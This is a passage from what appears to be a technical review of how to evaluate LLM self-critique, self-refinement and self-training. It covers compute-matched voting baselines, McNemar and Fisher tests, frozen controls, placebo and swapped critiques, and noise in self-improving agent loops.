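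All 18 numbers are negative, which is still striking, but they aren't independent evidence because the three results in each row share the same questions and pool of attempts. If we count each row once, chance alone would make all six negative one time in 64. Mirzaei also grouped these three methods together only after seeing results. The experiment is good evidence that self-inspection was a poor use of tokens for these models, but weaker evidence of how large the loss is.

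In five of the six rows, Self-Refine's final accuracy was identical to that of a single chain-of-thought attempt. Both methods ran without randomness, so Self-Refine probably started from that same attempt, and its three rounds of critique brought no net gain. It falls below the baseline because voting would have raised accuracy with the same number of tokens, so the losses don't mean that critique made the answers worse.

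Some of the vote's advantage comes from unfinished answers. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and on MATH-500 the methods that rely on a single response lost 10% or more of their answers to this limit. A vote needs only some of its attempts to finish. For the 7B model, Mirzaei repeated the analysis on the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method answered. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while Best-of-N went from 2.4 points below the baseline to 2.7 above it. The excluded questions were longer and harder, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

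### Choosing an answer or counting votes

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because a program can take a vote among the same eight solutions that the model wrote and chose from. Any difference between the vote and the model's choice must come from how the final answer was selected.

| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Program counts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
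| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

Counting was significantly better for the two smaller models. For the 7B model, the remaining differences could be chance.

The penalty shrank mainly because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model overruled the majority on 30 of 150 questions and the 7B model on only eight. When the 7B model disagreed with the vote and one of the two answers was right, it chose correctly 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. It would have to be right more than half the time to beat the vote. These percentages are based on very few questions, and a larger model might behave differently.

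The test may also underrate the models, because they had to reply with only the number of the best solution and could not write a critique before choosing. The smallest model picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time. Mirzaei notes that a model might do better if it scored each solution separately.

Outside judges can choose answers better than ordinary voting does. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a model judging its own candidate answers achieved almost none of the possible improvement or even made results worse. Votes by several other models, a form of external feedback, beat ordinary voting by 20 points on AIME 2024 with 12 candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tests judges on questions about videos, adds that a judge may beat ordinary voting simply because it is better at solving the question than the model that wrote the answers.

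### A critique loop that never ran

Mirzaei's test of Reflexion on the 1.5B model in effect measured a single attempt, because the model never reflected. It marked all 300 of its first answers correct, including 120 that were scored as wrong, so the procedure stopped each time before the first retry. Reflexion still appeared to be one of the better methods on this model, scoring 3.9 points above the equal-cost baseline on GSM8K and 1.7 points above it on MATH-500, though neither difference was significant. It did well in this comparison because a single attempt uses so little compute.

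When forced to reflect and retry, the same model fell 5.0 and 9.0 points below the baseline. The 3B model did use the original loop, retrying on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions, and scored about 1.5 points below the baseline on both. Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether such a loop ran, so evaluators should also report how often it did.

### Refinement that beat a vote

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, August 2026) reported the opposite result. The models made eight attempts at each question and put every attempt through four rounds of further reasoning, critique and correction. A program then took a vote among the eight final answers. The table compares this method's average results on five sets of mathematics problems with those of an ordinary vote over eight attempts.

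| Model | Eight-vote baseline | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 24.9% |

Both procedures start with eight attempts per question, but refinement uses more tokens. Each refined attempt takes 13 model calls, one for the first solution and three in each of four rounds. That makes 104 calls per question, compared with eight for the baseline. Bilal and colleagues measure the extra computation and say that they are not comparing the procedures at equal budgets.

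They argue that more votes would have helped little, because new attempts mostly repeat old ones. When they grouped solutions to AIME 2024 problems by similarity, two attempts fell into about 1.2 groups on average and 32 attempts into only about 2.5. This is a serious argument for refinement, because once more votes stop raising accuracy, even an inefficient critique could be a better use of the tokens. But they could have tested whether accuracy had levelled off at eight votes by running a vote over about 100 attempts.

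The largest gain may also be partly due to a weak starting point. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% with the vote to 58.0% with refinement. In Mirzaei's experiment, a model of the same size and family also scored 58.0% on 150 of those problems, using a simple count over eight attempts and no critique. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model, but it suggests that refinement may have recovered ability that a better prompt or version would have shown at once. Most of the gain also didn't depend on written critiques, since refinement without them still scored 55.6%.

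### A trained critic compared with plain retries

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested critique on agents that shop on a simulated website (WebShop) or run simulated science experiments (SciWorld). Its method, ECHO, trains an agent and a separate critic model together. The critic earns a reward when the agent's next attempt scores higher than the previous one.

To test whether the critiques did more than give the agent another try, the researchers had it attempt each task once and then eight more times, either with or without critiques. They then subtracted the first attempt's score from the average score of the eight new attempts.

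| Environment and stage of training | Gain without critique | Gain with critique |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop, middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| WebShop, late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld, early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| SciWorld, middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| SciWorld, late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

The critiques clearly improved the average attempt, but this baseline was much easier to beat than a majority vote. Repeated attempts become useful when something selects among them, and nothing did here. Without selection or critique, an agent that tries again will score about the same on average as it did the first time, so the baseline gain should be close to zero.

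The critic also had external feedback, because it saw the official score of the first attempt before writing its critique. If the researchers had used official scores to pick the best of the eight new attempts, the agent would also have improved without any critique.

The three experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compared different things:

| | Extra training | Task | What the critic sees | Baseline |
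|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaei | None | Mathematics | The model's own answers | Vote with the same number of tokens |
| Bilal and colleagues | None | Mathematics | The model's own reasoning | Vote with far fewer tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Agent and critic | Shopping, simulated science | The attempt and its official score | Average of new attempts |

### Larger models

For models above 7B, the evidence is mixed. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested models that reason at length before answering, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, voting over independent solutions beat having the model revise its solution up to seven times. For these revisions, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems.

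They then looked for the reason and found that the models explored less after seeing an earlier solution. Qwen3-14B, for instance, answered 147 to a question whose answer is 735, then gave nearly the same solution in the next round. Long prompts weren't the cause, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't lower Gemini's accuracy on programming problems.

This comparison matched the number of solutions, not the number of tokens. The models reasoned much more briefly when given a previous solution, so the chains probably used fewer tokens than the independent attempts. The gap might be smaller if both used the same number of tokens.

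Two comparisons at similar token counts favor revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) gave Qwen3-30B budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Revision beat voting by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget, possibly because the independent attempts had to share the budget, which leaves few tokens for each when the total is 2,000. In *CoRefine*, an 8B DeepSeek model scored 11.7 points above a 20-vote baseline on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, with almost the same number of tokens.

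None of these experiments covers the frontier models of 2026. Gu and colleagues finished their work before September 2025, and the other experiments used models far from the frontier. A developer who claims that self-critique helps a current model therefore needs to compare it with new attempts by that model at equal cost, across a range of budgets.

### When votes can't be counted

Majority voting requires answers that a program can compare. Two good summaries of an article will differ in nearly every sentence, so voting can't select one. Mirzaei points out that self-critique may well do better than the other methods on such tasks, because voting, the strongest alternative, isn't available. Madaan and colleagues found a preference for revised dialogue replies, which could be an example. A fair test would use the same number of tokens to generate several new replies, let the model choose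 one, and have independent readers compare it with the revised reply.

Voting can also fail on tasks where answers are clearly right or wrong. The satisfiability problems on which Stav and colleagues saw large gains may have many valid solutions, so even a model that is always right may never give the same one twice. The natural baseline for these problems is to generate new assignments, check each against the clauses, and stop when one passes.

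Computer programs pose the same problem, since two correct programs can look completely different. Gu and colleagues ran each program on a set of tests and kept the one that passed the most. Independent attempts beat revision even with this selection method.

In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had more success with a model they trained to check and revise solutions to competitive programming problems. The model works on up to 16 solutions in parallel, for up to 16 rounds each, and submits the one that passes the model's checks most often. It breaks ties by choosing the earliest, because revision can break a correct program.

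This system solved as many problems as a perfect judge would by picking the best of 16 attempts from the underlying model. No method of choosing among those attempts could have done better, so revision must have produced solutions that they didn't contain. But the system used 7.6 million tokens per problem, while 16 attempts would have used at most about 2 million. The model could have used the remaining tokens to make dozens more attempts, some of which might also have been correct.

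## Telling a real gain from chance variation

In the invented example with 200 questions, revision repaired 20 answers and damaged 12, a gain of 4 percentage points. A revision step with no real effect on accuracy would also change some answers, and it would rarely repair exactly as many as it damaged. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often chance alone would produce a gain this large before crediting it to the critique.

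### Testing 20 repairs against 12 damages

The usual test for such data is the exact McNemar test. It uses only the 32 questions whose result changed, since the other 168 don't favor either version. If revision had no overall effect, each change would be as likely to be a repair as a damage, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 32 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction:

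p = 2 × [C(32, 20) + C(32, 21) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³² ≈ 0.22

C(32, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the 32 changes. A useless revision step would produce an imbalance this large in more than one experiment out of five, so the 4-point gain could easily be chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. With 32 changes, that requires a split of at least 23 to 9, or a gain of 7 points.

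A p-value of 0.22 leaves open whether revision helps, because the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.5 percentage points to a gain of about 9.5. If revision really repairs 10% of all answers and damages 6%, an evaluator would need about 800 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result.

The same net gain can be much stronger evidence when fewer answers change. Eight repairs and no damage would also add 4 points on 200 questions, but with a p-value of 0.008. This is another reason to publish each question's result and not just the totals. When GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers to 183 in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the p-value could have been anywhere from 0.008 to 0.17, depending on the number of repairs, which the totals don't show.

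The McNemar test is paired because it compares two answers to the same question. An unpaired test would treat scores of 120 and 128 out of 200 as results on two unrelated sets of questions, and would give a p-value of about 0.41. The paired test is more sensitive because a hard question is hard for both versions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

A statistically significant paired test can still be weak evidence if it comes from one run. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own correct solutions and tested it on 200 general-knowledge questions. In one run, the trained model correctly answered 25 questions it had missed before training and missed 11 it had answered correctly, a 7-point improvement (p = 0.029). When they repeated the test on the same stored models, the improvement was 2 points (p = 0.60). All three of their runs showed some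 gain, so the effect may be real, but anyone who had only the 7-point run would have been too confident about the size of the gain.

### An untrained model that seems to learn

The main experiments in *Phantom Gains*, published in August 2026, are about training, but the same problem arises there as in revision. Researchers increasingly judge self-training by listing the problems a model solves only after training ("learned") and those it solves only before ("corrupted"), which correspond to repairs and damages. Xu and colleagues asked how many problems would appear on these lists when nothing has changed.

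One study used a frozen control, which is an unchanged model put through the same evaluation as the trained one. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered 200 problems from MATH-500 twice. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and should therefore give the same answer each time. Without any training, the model appeared to learn 6 problems, which it solved only on the second run, and to lose 9, which it solved only on the first.

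A McNemar test would correctly find no net change here (p = 0.61). But someone who relied on the two counts alone would report that the model had lost more abilities than it gained. If the answers in the 200-question example were equally unstable, about 15 of them would change without any revision. These chance changes inflate both the repair rate and the damage rate, even when they don't affect the net gain.

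Most of the flips came from batching. A server processes many requests together, and the makeup of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last decimal place. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In one geometry problem, the two answers were identical for 1,523 characters and then diverged mid-sentence. One reached the correct result, 180, and the other reached 120.

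To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues sent the same 200 problems twice with 64 requests running at once, and twice one at a time. Sixteen verdicts flipped between the two runs with simultaneous requests, and four flipped between the two runs with single requests. Sending requests one at a time therefore reduces the flips, but a user of a hosted model can't remove the rest, which may come from other customers' requests on the same server.

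Instead of relying on single answers, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each problem and measured the share that were right, called the solve rate. A problem changed status only if its solve rate moved clearly from one side of 50% to the other. By this measure, the untrained model showed no gains and went from solving to failing on one problem. On a larger set of 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, 18.9% of problems changed status when judged by greedy answers, compared with 0.8% when judged by solve rates.

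### Apparent new abilities

A model's solve rate can rise because it solves new kinds of problems or only because it has become more reliable at problems it sometimes solved before. To separate the two, some researchers call a problem "expanded" if the original model never solved it in a fixed number of samples and the trained model solves it at least once.

Xu and colleagues applied this rule to the untrained Qwen3-8B and 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. In the first evaluation, the model failed 25 of the problems in all 128 samples. In the second, it solved seven of these 25, each exactly once. On one of the seven, it usually divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768, but one sample happened to avoid this error. Zero successes in 128 samples shows only that the solve rate is probably below about 2.3%, so we should expect an occasional lucky success.

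Requiring two successes removed all seven cases in this one comparison, but it did not eliminate false positives in a larger set. Every training experiment in the study started by evaluating the untrained model, which gave the researchers 11 such evaluations, or 110 before-and-after pairs. Across these pairs, the two-success rule still marked 5.8% of unsolved problems as expanded, and 13.6% in the worst pair. One self-trained model scored 4.8%, which is no higher than the untrained model's 5.8%, though it had looked like a small real effect when compared with a false-positive rate of zero.

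A single evaluation of the untrained model, used as a frozen control, can mislead researchers. Even with four evaluations, the estimated false-positive rate could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. It took nine evaluations to get reliably within 2 percentage points of the full estimate.

### The replacement test

Xu and colleagues dropped the fixed threshold and pooled all 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 samples per problem. They then used Fisher's exact test to compare the trained model's 128 samples with this pool.

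Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 samples and the trained model solved it twice in 128. If training made no difference, the two successes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 1,536 samples. The chance that both fall among the trained model's 128 is (128/1,536) × (127/1,535), or about 0.007. With only one success, the chance would be 0.083, which is too high to count as evidence.

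Testing 60 problems at the 0.05 level could produce up to three false detections on average, so the p-values need a correction for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. Xu and colleagues used a less strict method, false-discovery-rate control, which aims to keep false detections to 5% of all detections on average. It sorts the 60 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/60, and counts the first k as detections.

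The whole procedure was checked by treating each of the 11 evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model. It detected no improvement in any of them. Without the correction for multiple tests, it would have reported 13 improvements in 660 tests.

### Self-training compared with a stronger teacher

Xu and colleagues used this test to compare three forms of self-training against distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, here OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. All methods used the same practice problems for three rounds, and the first, second and last methods in the table trained on similar numbers of examples. "Rarely solved" means the untrained model got at most five of its 1,408 samples right.

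| Training method | Change in accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems improved (of 22) | Other problems improved (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers that match the majority vote, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Own answers that match the answer key (STaR) | +1.8 | 2 | 9 |
| Majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 | 11 |
| Correct answers from the stronger teacher, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 26, 26, 25 |
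| No training, 11 evaluations | – | 0 | 0 |

Distillation improved 8 to 11 of the rarely solved problems, while self-training improved 0 to 2. Distillation also raised overall accuracy far more, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. In a regression that controlled for each method's overall gain, distillation still had an additional gain on rarely solved problems, well beyond that of any self-training method.

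The evidence doesn't settle whether self-training can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve at all before. The untrained model never solved 10 of the 22 problems. Across all runs, distillation improved results on five of these, while majority-vote training and the other self-training methods improved results on at most a few. The paper compares five with two, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.35). Xu and colleagues also state that no self-trained model solved any of these ten in more than one of 128 samples. This conflicts with their results table, which lists two improvements from self-training on these problems, because an improvement needs at least two correct samples to pass the test.

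Self-training also made the model worse at some problems it could already solve. Of 1,163 borderline problems, STaR gained 149 and lost 106, while majority-vote training gained 145 and lost 88. An untrained model evaluated the same number of times typically appeared to gain 10 and lose 8. More than half of the losses were larger than any change in solve rate that the untrained model showed. STaR's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run, so the average alone does not show its 106 losses.

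One of these losses involved converting 199 to binary and subtracting the number of zeros from the number of ones. The model solved this in 104 of 128 samples before majority-vote training and in only 8 afterwards. It still found the right binary number, 11000111, but counted six ones instead of five. A majority vote wouldn't catch this error, because the wrong count had become the most common answer.

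### Seven measurement failures

*Phantom Gains* describes seven shortcuts that would each have led to a false conclusion in the study:

| Shortcut | False conclusion | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judging each problem by one greedy answer | An untrained model loses nine abilities and gains six | Frozen control and repeated samples |
| Treating one success as a new ability | An untrained model expands to 7 of 25 unsolved problems | Test against pooled evaluations |
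| Ignoring answers cut off by a length limit | Distillation is the most destructive method | Record how many answers are cut off |
| Using too few problems | Two methods do the same amount of damage | Calculate the required sample size first |
| Training only once | Majority-vote training does less damage than STaR | At least three training runs |
| Testing refusals with 10 prompts | Self-training makes the model refuse 10 points fewer harmful requests | More prompts and repeated tests |
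| Running the frozen control once | Requiring two successes removes every false expansion | Many evaluations of the untrained model |

After one round of distillation on the borderline problems, the model had picked up its teacher's wordy style, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The scoring program marked these answers wrong, so the model appeared to have lost 177 abilities. Among the answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. This may be because the finished answers came from easier problems, but the other methods didn't show a comparable rise.

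Training is also random, and taking more samples from a single trained model can't measure that randomness. A training seed is the number that fixes random choices such as the starting values of new weights and the order of examples. Across three seeds, STaR lost between 0.45 and 0.74 problems for each one it gained. For majority-vote training, the figures were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, which is a net gain with the first seed but a net loss with the other two. An uncertainty interval based on the first run alone covered about a third of the range across seeds.

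The reinforcement-learning method was even less predictable. On the AIME experiment, all three runs ended with the model repeating itself without reaching an answer, after one, two or three rounds depending on the seed. In one run, the accuracy of the majority votes used as rewards rose from 77.9% to 85.1% in the same round that the share of test answers cut off rose from 47% to 96%, so the model's agreement with itself did not predict the failure.

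These measurement lessons apply widely, but the comparison between self-training and distillation rests on narrow evidence. Every trained model started from Qwen3-8B, which is far smaller than a frontier model, and training lasted only about 270 steps. All the main tests were in mathematics. The model could already solve most of its practice problems, so it had little chance to learn from anything as hard as AIME. Longer training, or a method that generates harder problems as the model improves, might give a different result. The borderline problems were probably in Qwen's original training data, so some of the damage may have been lost recall of memorized answers.

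### Agents that learn from one task to the next

Chance affects results more when an agent saves notes after each task and uses them in later ones, because one lucky or unlucky result early on can change the notes and, through them, many later results. In August 2026, Ye, Li and colleagues measured this effect in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* with two note-taking methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. They had agents using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, carry out tasks on websites, and repeated each experiment three times.

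The agent's scores varied even without notes. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing software projects, its best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart. With ReasoningBank, the gap grew to 7.8 points. Across both methods and 12 groups of tasks, the spread between runs increased in 17 of 24 cases.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and the increase was less consistent with other models. In 12 comparisons per model, ReasoningBank increased the spread eight times for GPT-5-mini, seven times for GPT-OSS-120B and five times for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is therefore modest evidence that notes make results less stable. All three models had gaps of 8 points or more between runs in some groups of tasks, which is much stronger evidence against relying on a single run.

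Ye and colleagues traced one source of variation in map tasks. When a route planner failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance from coordinates and happened to get the right answer. It then saved a note describing this as a useful strategy. The earlier the note appeared in a run, the more often the agent used the strategy afterwards.

ReasoningBank raised the average success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, from 54.8% to 56.3%. A McNemar test on individual tasks would be misleading because all tasks in a run depend on the same growing set of notes, so only whole runs are independent. Ye and colleagues therefore used Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups of runs relative to their spread. The p-value was 0.23 with three runs and 0.07 with six, so the gain still wasn't significant.

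The order of the tasks made a larger difference than the notes did. WebArena's default order starts with easier tasks: the agent without notes solved about 75% of the early ones, but fewer than 40% after roughly the first 150. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5. The table shows success rates for three models, with one of the two shuffled orders:

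| Model | No notes | ReasoningBank, default order | ReasoningBank, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |

When the order was shuffled, the agents did worse with notes than without them, even though the researchers told them truthfully after each task whether they had succeeded. Better information about the tasks and websites helped GPT-5-mini write more useful notes and raised its shuffled score to 52.7%, still below its score without notes. Order made little difference on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, where ReasoningBank scored between 55.6% and 56.4% in all three orders, compared with 54.9% without notes.

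A developer who reports a gain from one run in the default order has tested only one favorable case. Testing several shuffled orders, with repeated runs of each, comes closer to real use because users won't send an agent their easiest requests first. In this study, one run through WebArena without notes cost about $25.

### Keeping the best of many changes

Some agents propose a long series of changes to their own code or prompts and keep each one that beats the best score so far. This makes chance variation look like progress. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates what would happen if every proposal were useless and all differences in score were independent noise.

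If none of the proposed changes has any real effect, the first still has a one-in-two chance of beating the original score. The second has a one-in-three chance of being the best of three scores, the third a one-in-four chance of being the best of four, and so on. After 25 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/26, or about 2.9. After 99 proposals, the best score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the original. The unaided agent's scores on the GitLab tasks had a standard deviation of 2 points, so 99 useless changes would appear to raise the score by about 5 points.

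Versions are usually tested on the same tasks, so their scores aren't fully independent, and the false gain may be smaller than it would be with independent scores. Developers can measure it by running the same loop with proposals that can't help or with shuffled feedback. They can also accept a change only if it raises the score by more than the noise. In any case, they should measure the final gain on held-out tasks, where the winning version no longer benefits from the luck that got it selected.

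Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that each improvement should help the system find further ones. About 60% tested the result on tasks that were not used to select changes. Only 22% repeated the whole improvement process at least twice and tested the outcomes independently. An AI assistant did much of the classification and made a fair number of errors. People checked a smaller random sample and found lower shares, 45% and 14%.

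## Testing whether the critique's content caused the gain

A gain can be larger than chance would explain, and larger than that of a baseline that uses the same compute, even if the critique's content did not contribute to it. In the train example, suppose the model criticizes its wrong answer of 16:05 by falsely claiming that the train crosses into another time zone. The request for a corrected answer makes the model redo the sum, and this time it ignores the critique and gets the right answer, 16:15. Because the log contains an error, a critique and a correction, the critique can appear to have helped even though it misidentified the error.

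To find out whether the content did the work, researchers change the critique and keep everything else the same.

| Test | What the model gets when it revises | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Its old answer and a request to revise | Would a second attempt have helped as much? |
| Placebo | A generic message in place of the critique | Would any message about errors have done? |
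| Swap | A real critique of another case | Does the critique have to fit the case? |
| Correct critique | Reliable information about the error | Can the model use a good critique? |
| Scoring by revisions | One critique, used for several revisions | Does a critique that reads well also help? |

Suppose an evaluator adds two controls to the invented 200-question experiment, in which critique and revision raised the number of right answers from 120 to 128. Revision without a critique gives 122 right answers, and revision after a generic message gives 125. The second attempt accounts for two of the eight extra right answers, the generic message for three, and the critiques' specific content for the last three. These differences are too small to rule out chance. Even if three wrong answers were corrected and no right answers were lost, a McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25. An evaluator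 therefore needs many more questions to separate the causes of a gain than to detect the gain.

### Removing the critique

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of removing the critique in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model criticized its own replies to harmful requests, following a written principle, and then rewrote them. In a second version, it rewrote them without a critique. A separate model trained on preference data scored how harmless the replies were. Critiques improved the scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally more harmless than its first replies. For large models, the request to remove harmful content was probably enough to produce the improvement without a critique.

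Bai and colleagues kept critiques in their main method, partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. A critique can do this only if it shaped the revision, and their comparison gave reason to doubt that it did.

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*. They assigned the first answer, the critique and the revision to separate Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Revising with a critique from even the smallest model beat revising without one, by about 10 percentage points on planning meetings, 8 on logic puzzles, 5 on news summaries and 9 to 11 on making programs faster. These figures are averages over pipelines in which the size of the answering or revising model varied.

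They conclude that extra computation can't explain the whole benefit. The baseline rules out a second pass as the full explanation, but it doesn't account for the critic's own computation, and there was no placebo critique. The critic's prompt also included worked examples for each task, so even a poor critique might have helped by restating what a good answer requires. Replacing the critique with a generic reminder of the same length would have tested this.

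The critic's quality mattered little, which gives some reason to suspect such an effect. Replacing the critic with larger ones, up to 53 times its size, changed the score for faster programs by only 4 points, while varying the reviser over the same range of sizes changed it by 50. The researchers read samples of the critiques and found that the large critic mostly noticed additional errors and that the revisers didn't always use this information. On the logic puzzles, 36% of the smallest model's critiques and 30% of the largest model's were misleading.

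Outside feedback also tends to help weak revisers most. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed the problem in 70% of naturalistic examples without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. The large model could find most of the problems by itself, so feedback helped it less.

### Retries with and without self-feedback

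In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) extended the removal test to ten attempts per problem. After each wrong attempt, the model received no feedback, its own feedback, or feedback from another model acting as its teacher. A program checked every attempt and stopped at the first correct one, so accuracy could not fall. The table gives the average gain in percentage points from the first attempt to the tenth.

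| Task | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

Plain retries produced 68–84% of the gain seen with self-feedback. A developer who reported only the 24.7-point gain on mathematics would credit the critiques with about 21 points that the model could have gained without them.

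Part of the remaining difference also comes from outside information rather than self-critique. On the programming problems, the model that wrote the feedback was told which tests the program had failed, and on the grid puzzles it was given a description of how the answer differed from the hidden solution. Self-feedback added the most on these two tasks. On the language puzzles, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether final accuracy with self-feedback was slightly above or slightly below that of plain retries.

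The best teachers clearly added more, which suggests that the models could use good feedback but seldom wrote it for themselves. This advantage is somewhat inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each model after seeing the results.

### Placebo critiques

Removing a critique also shortens the prompt and removes any indication that the answer has a fault. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) raises this objection to earlier studies of self-correction, including the one by Huang and colleagues. If researchers remove the whole message, they can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of what the message contained.

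*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that write code, defines a placebo as a control that keeps the fixed parts of the prompt but either removes the information about the error or pairs it with the wrong task. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the first kind in one of its control conditions, replacing the critic's comments with "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it," which fits any wrong answer. If this message helps as much as a real critique, the model only needed to know that it had made a mistake.

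Some feedback passes this test. *Falsification, Not Exposure* found that generic diagnostic points couldn't replace evidence from running a program, such as an input on which the code fails. That evidence is external feedback, so the result doesn't carry over to self-critique, in which a model may wrongly claim, for example, that its code mishandles negative numbers.

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), the correctness and content of criticisms seemed largely irrelevant to how well GPT-4 did at graph coloring, in which linked points of a network must have different colors. This appeared to hold both when the criticisms came from GPT-4 and when they came from an external program that checked the coloring correctly. GPT-4 was bad at these problems to begin with, so it may have lacked the skill to turn even a correct criticism into a better coloring.

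### A real critique of the wrong case

Generic messages are vaguer than real critiques, and a model might respond to specific detail even when it is irrelevant. Researchers can check this by giving the model a real critique of a different case.

*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) tested whether the content of feedback matters. A model rewrote an abstract repeatedly until its versions hardly changed, then received targeted, generic or mismatched feedback. The researchers measured how far its next version moved from the one it would have written without feedback. The distance was about 0.54 with targeted feedback, 0.43 with mismatched feedback and 0.26 with generic feedback. Only targeted feedback produced a measurable useful change, and that change was small, about 0.09. A large rewrite after a critique is therefore poor evidence that the critique was good.

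A suitable wrong critique is hard to find. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) applies the swap test to models that repair mathematical proofs after a proof checker has rejected them. One control uses the checker's error message from another problem, but that message may also differ from the correct one in length and type of error, and either difference could affect the result. Another control therefore uses wrong messages of similar length from the same broad class of errors. However, for 37 of the 137 problems in the test of DeepSeek-Prover, this "wrong" message was identical to the correct one. The control gave the model the correct feedback on those problems, which would make the feedback's relevance look less important than it is.

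### Prompt optimizers that diagnose false errors

A model can also diagnose faults in a prompt. In automatic prompt optimization, an optimizer model reads questions that a target model got wrong, describes what was wrong with the prompt, and writes a new one. Like an agent that changes its own instructions, the optimizer gives a reason for each change, and the new prompt's score seems to confirm that reason.

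In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered the target model's answers and had GPT-4 diagnose the altered versions as if they were the model's own mistakes. On three of four tasks, the prompts still improved about as much as they did with real errors. On the fourth, which involved counting objects, the results were slightly worse. The comparison is rough because the paper presents it only as curves, without a statistical test.

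GPT-4's diagnoses of real and false errors were also similar. For the counting task, it often wrote that the target model might not count "a" or "an" as one. This point appeared in 20% of its diagnoses of real errors by Llama-2 and 12% of its diagnoses of false errors. GPT-4 sometimes raised it again when the prompt already dealt with it. From the second round on, more than half of the diagnoses repeated a point GPT-4 had already made about the same prompt. Ma and colleagues suspect that it was guessing from general knowledge of the task instead of working out the cause from the examples.

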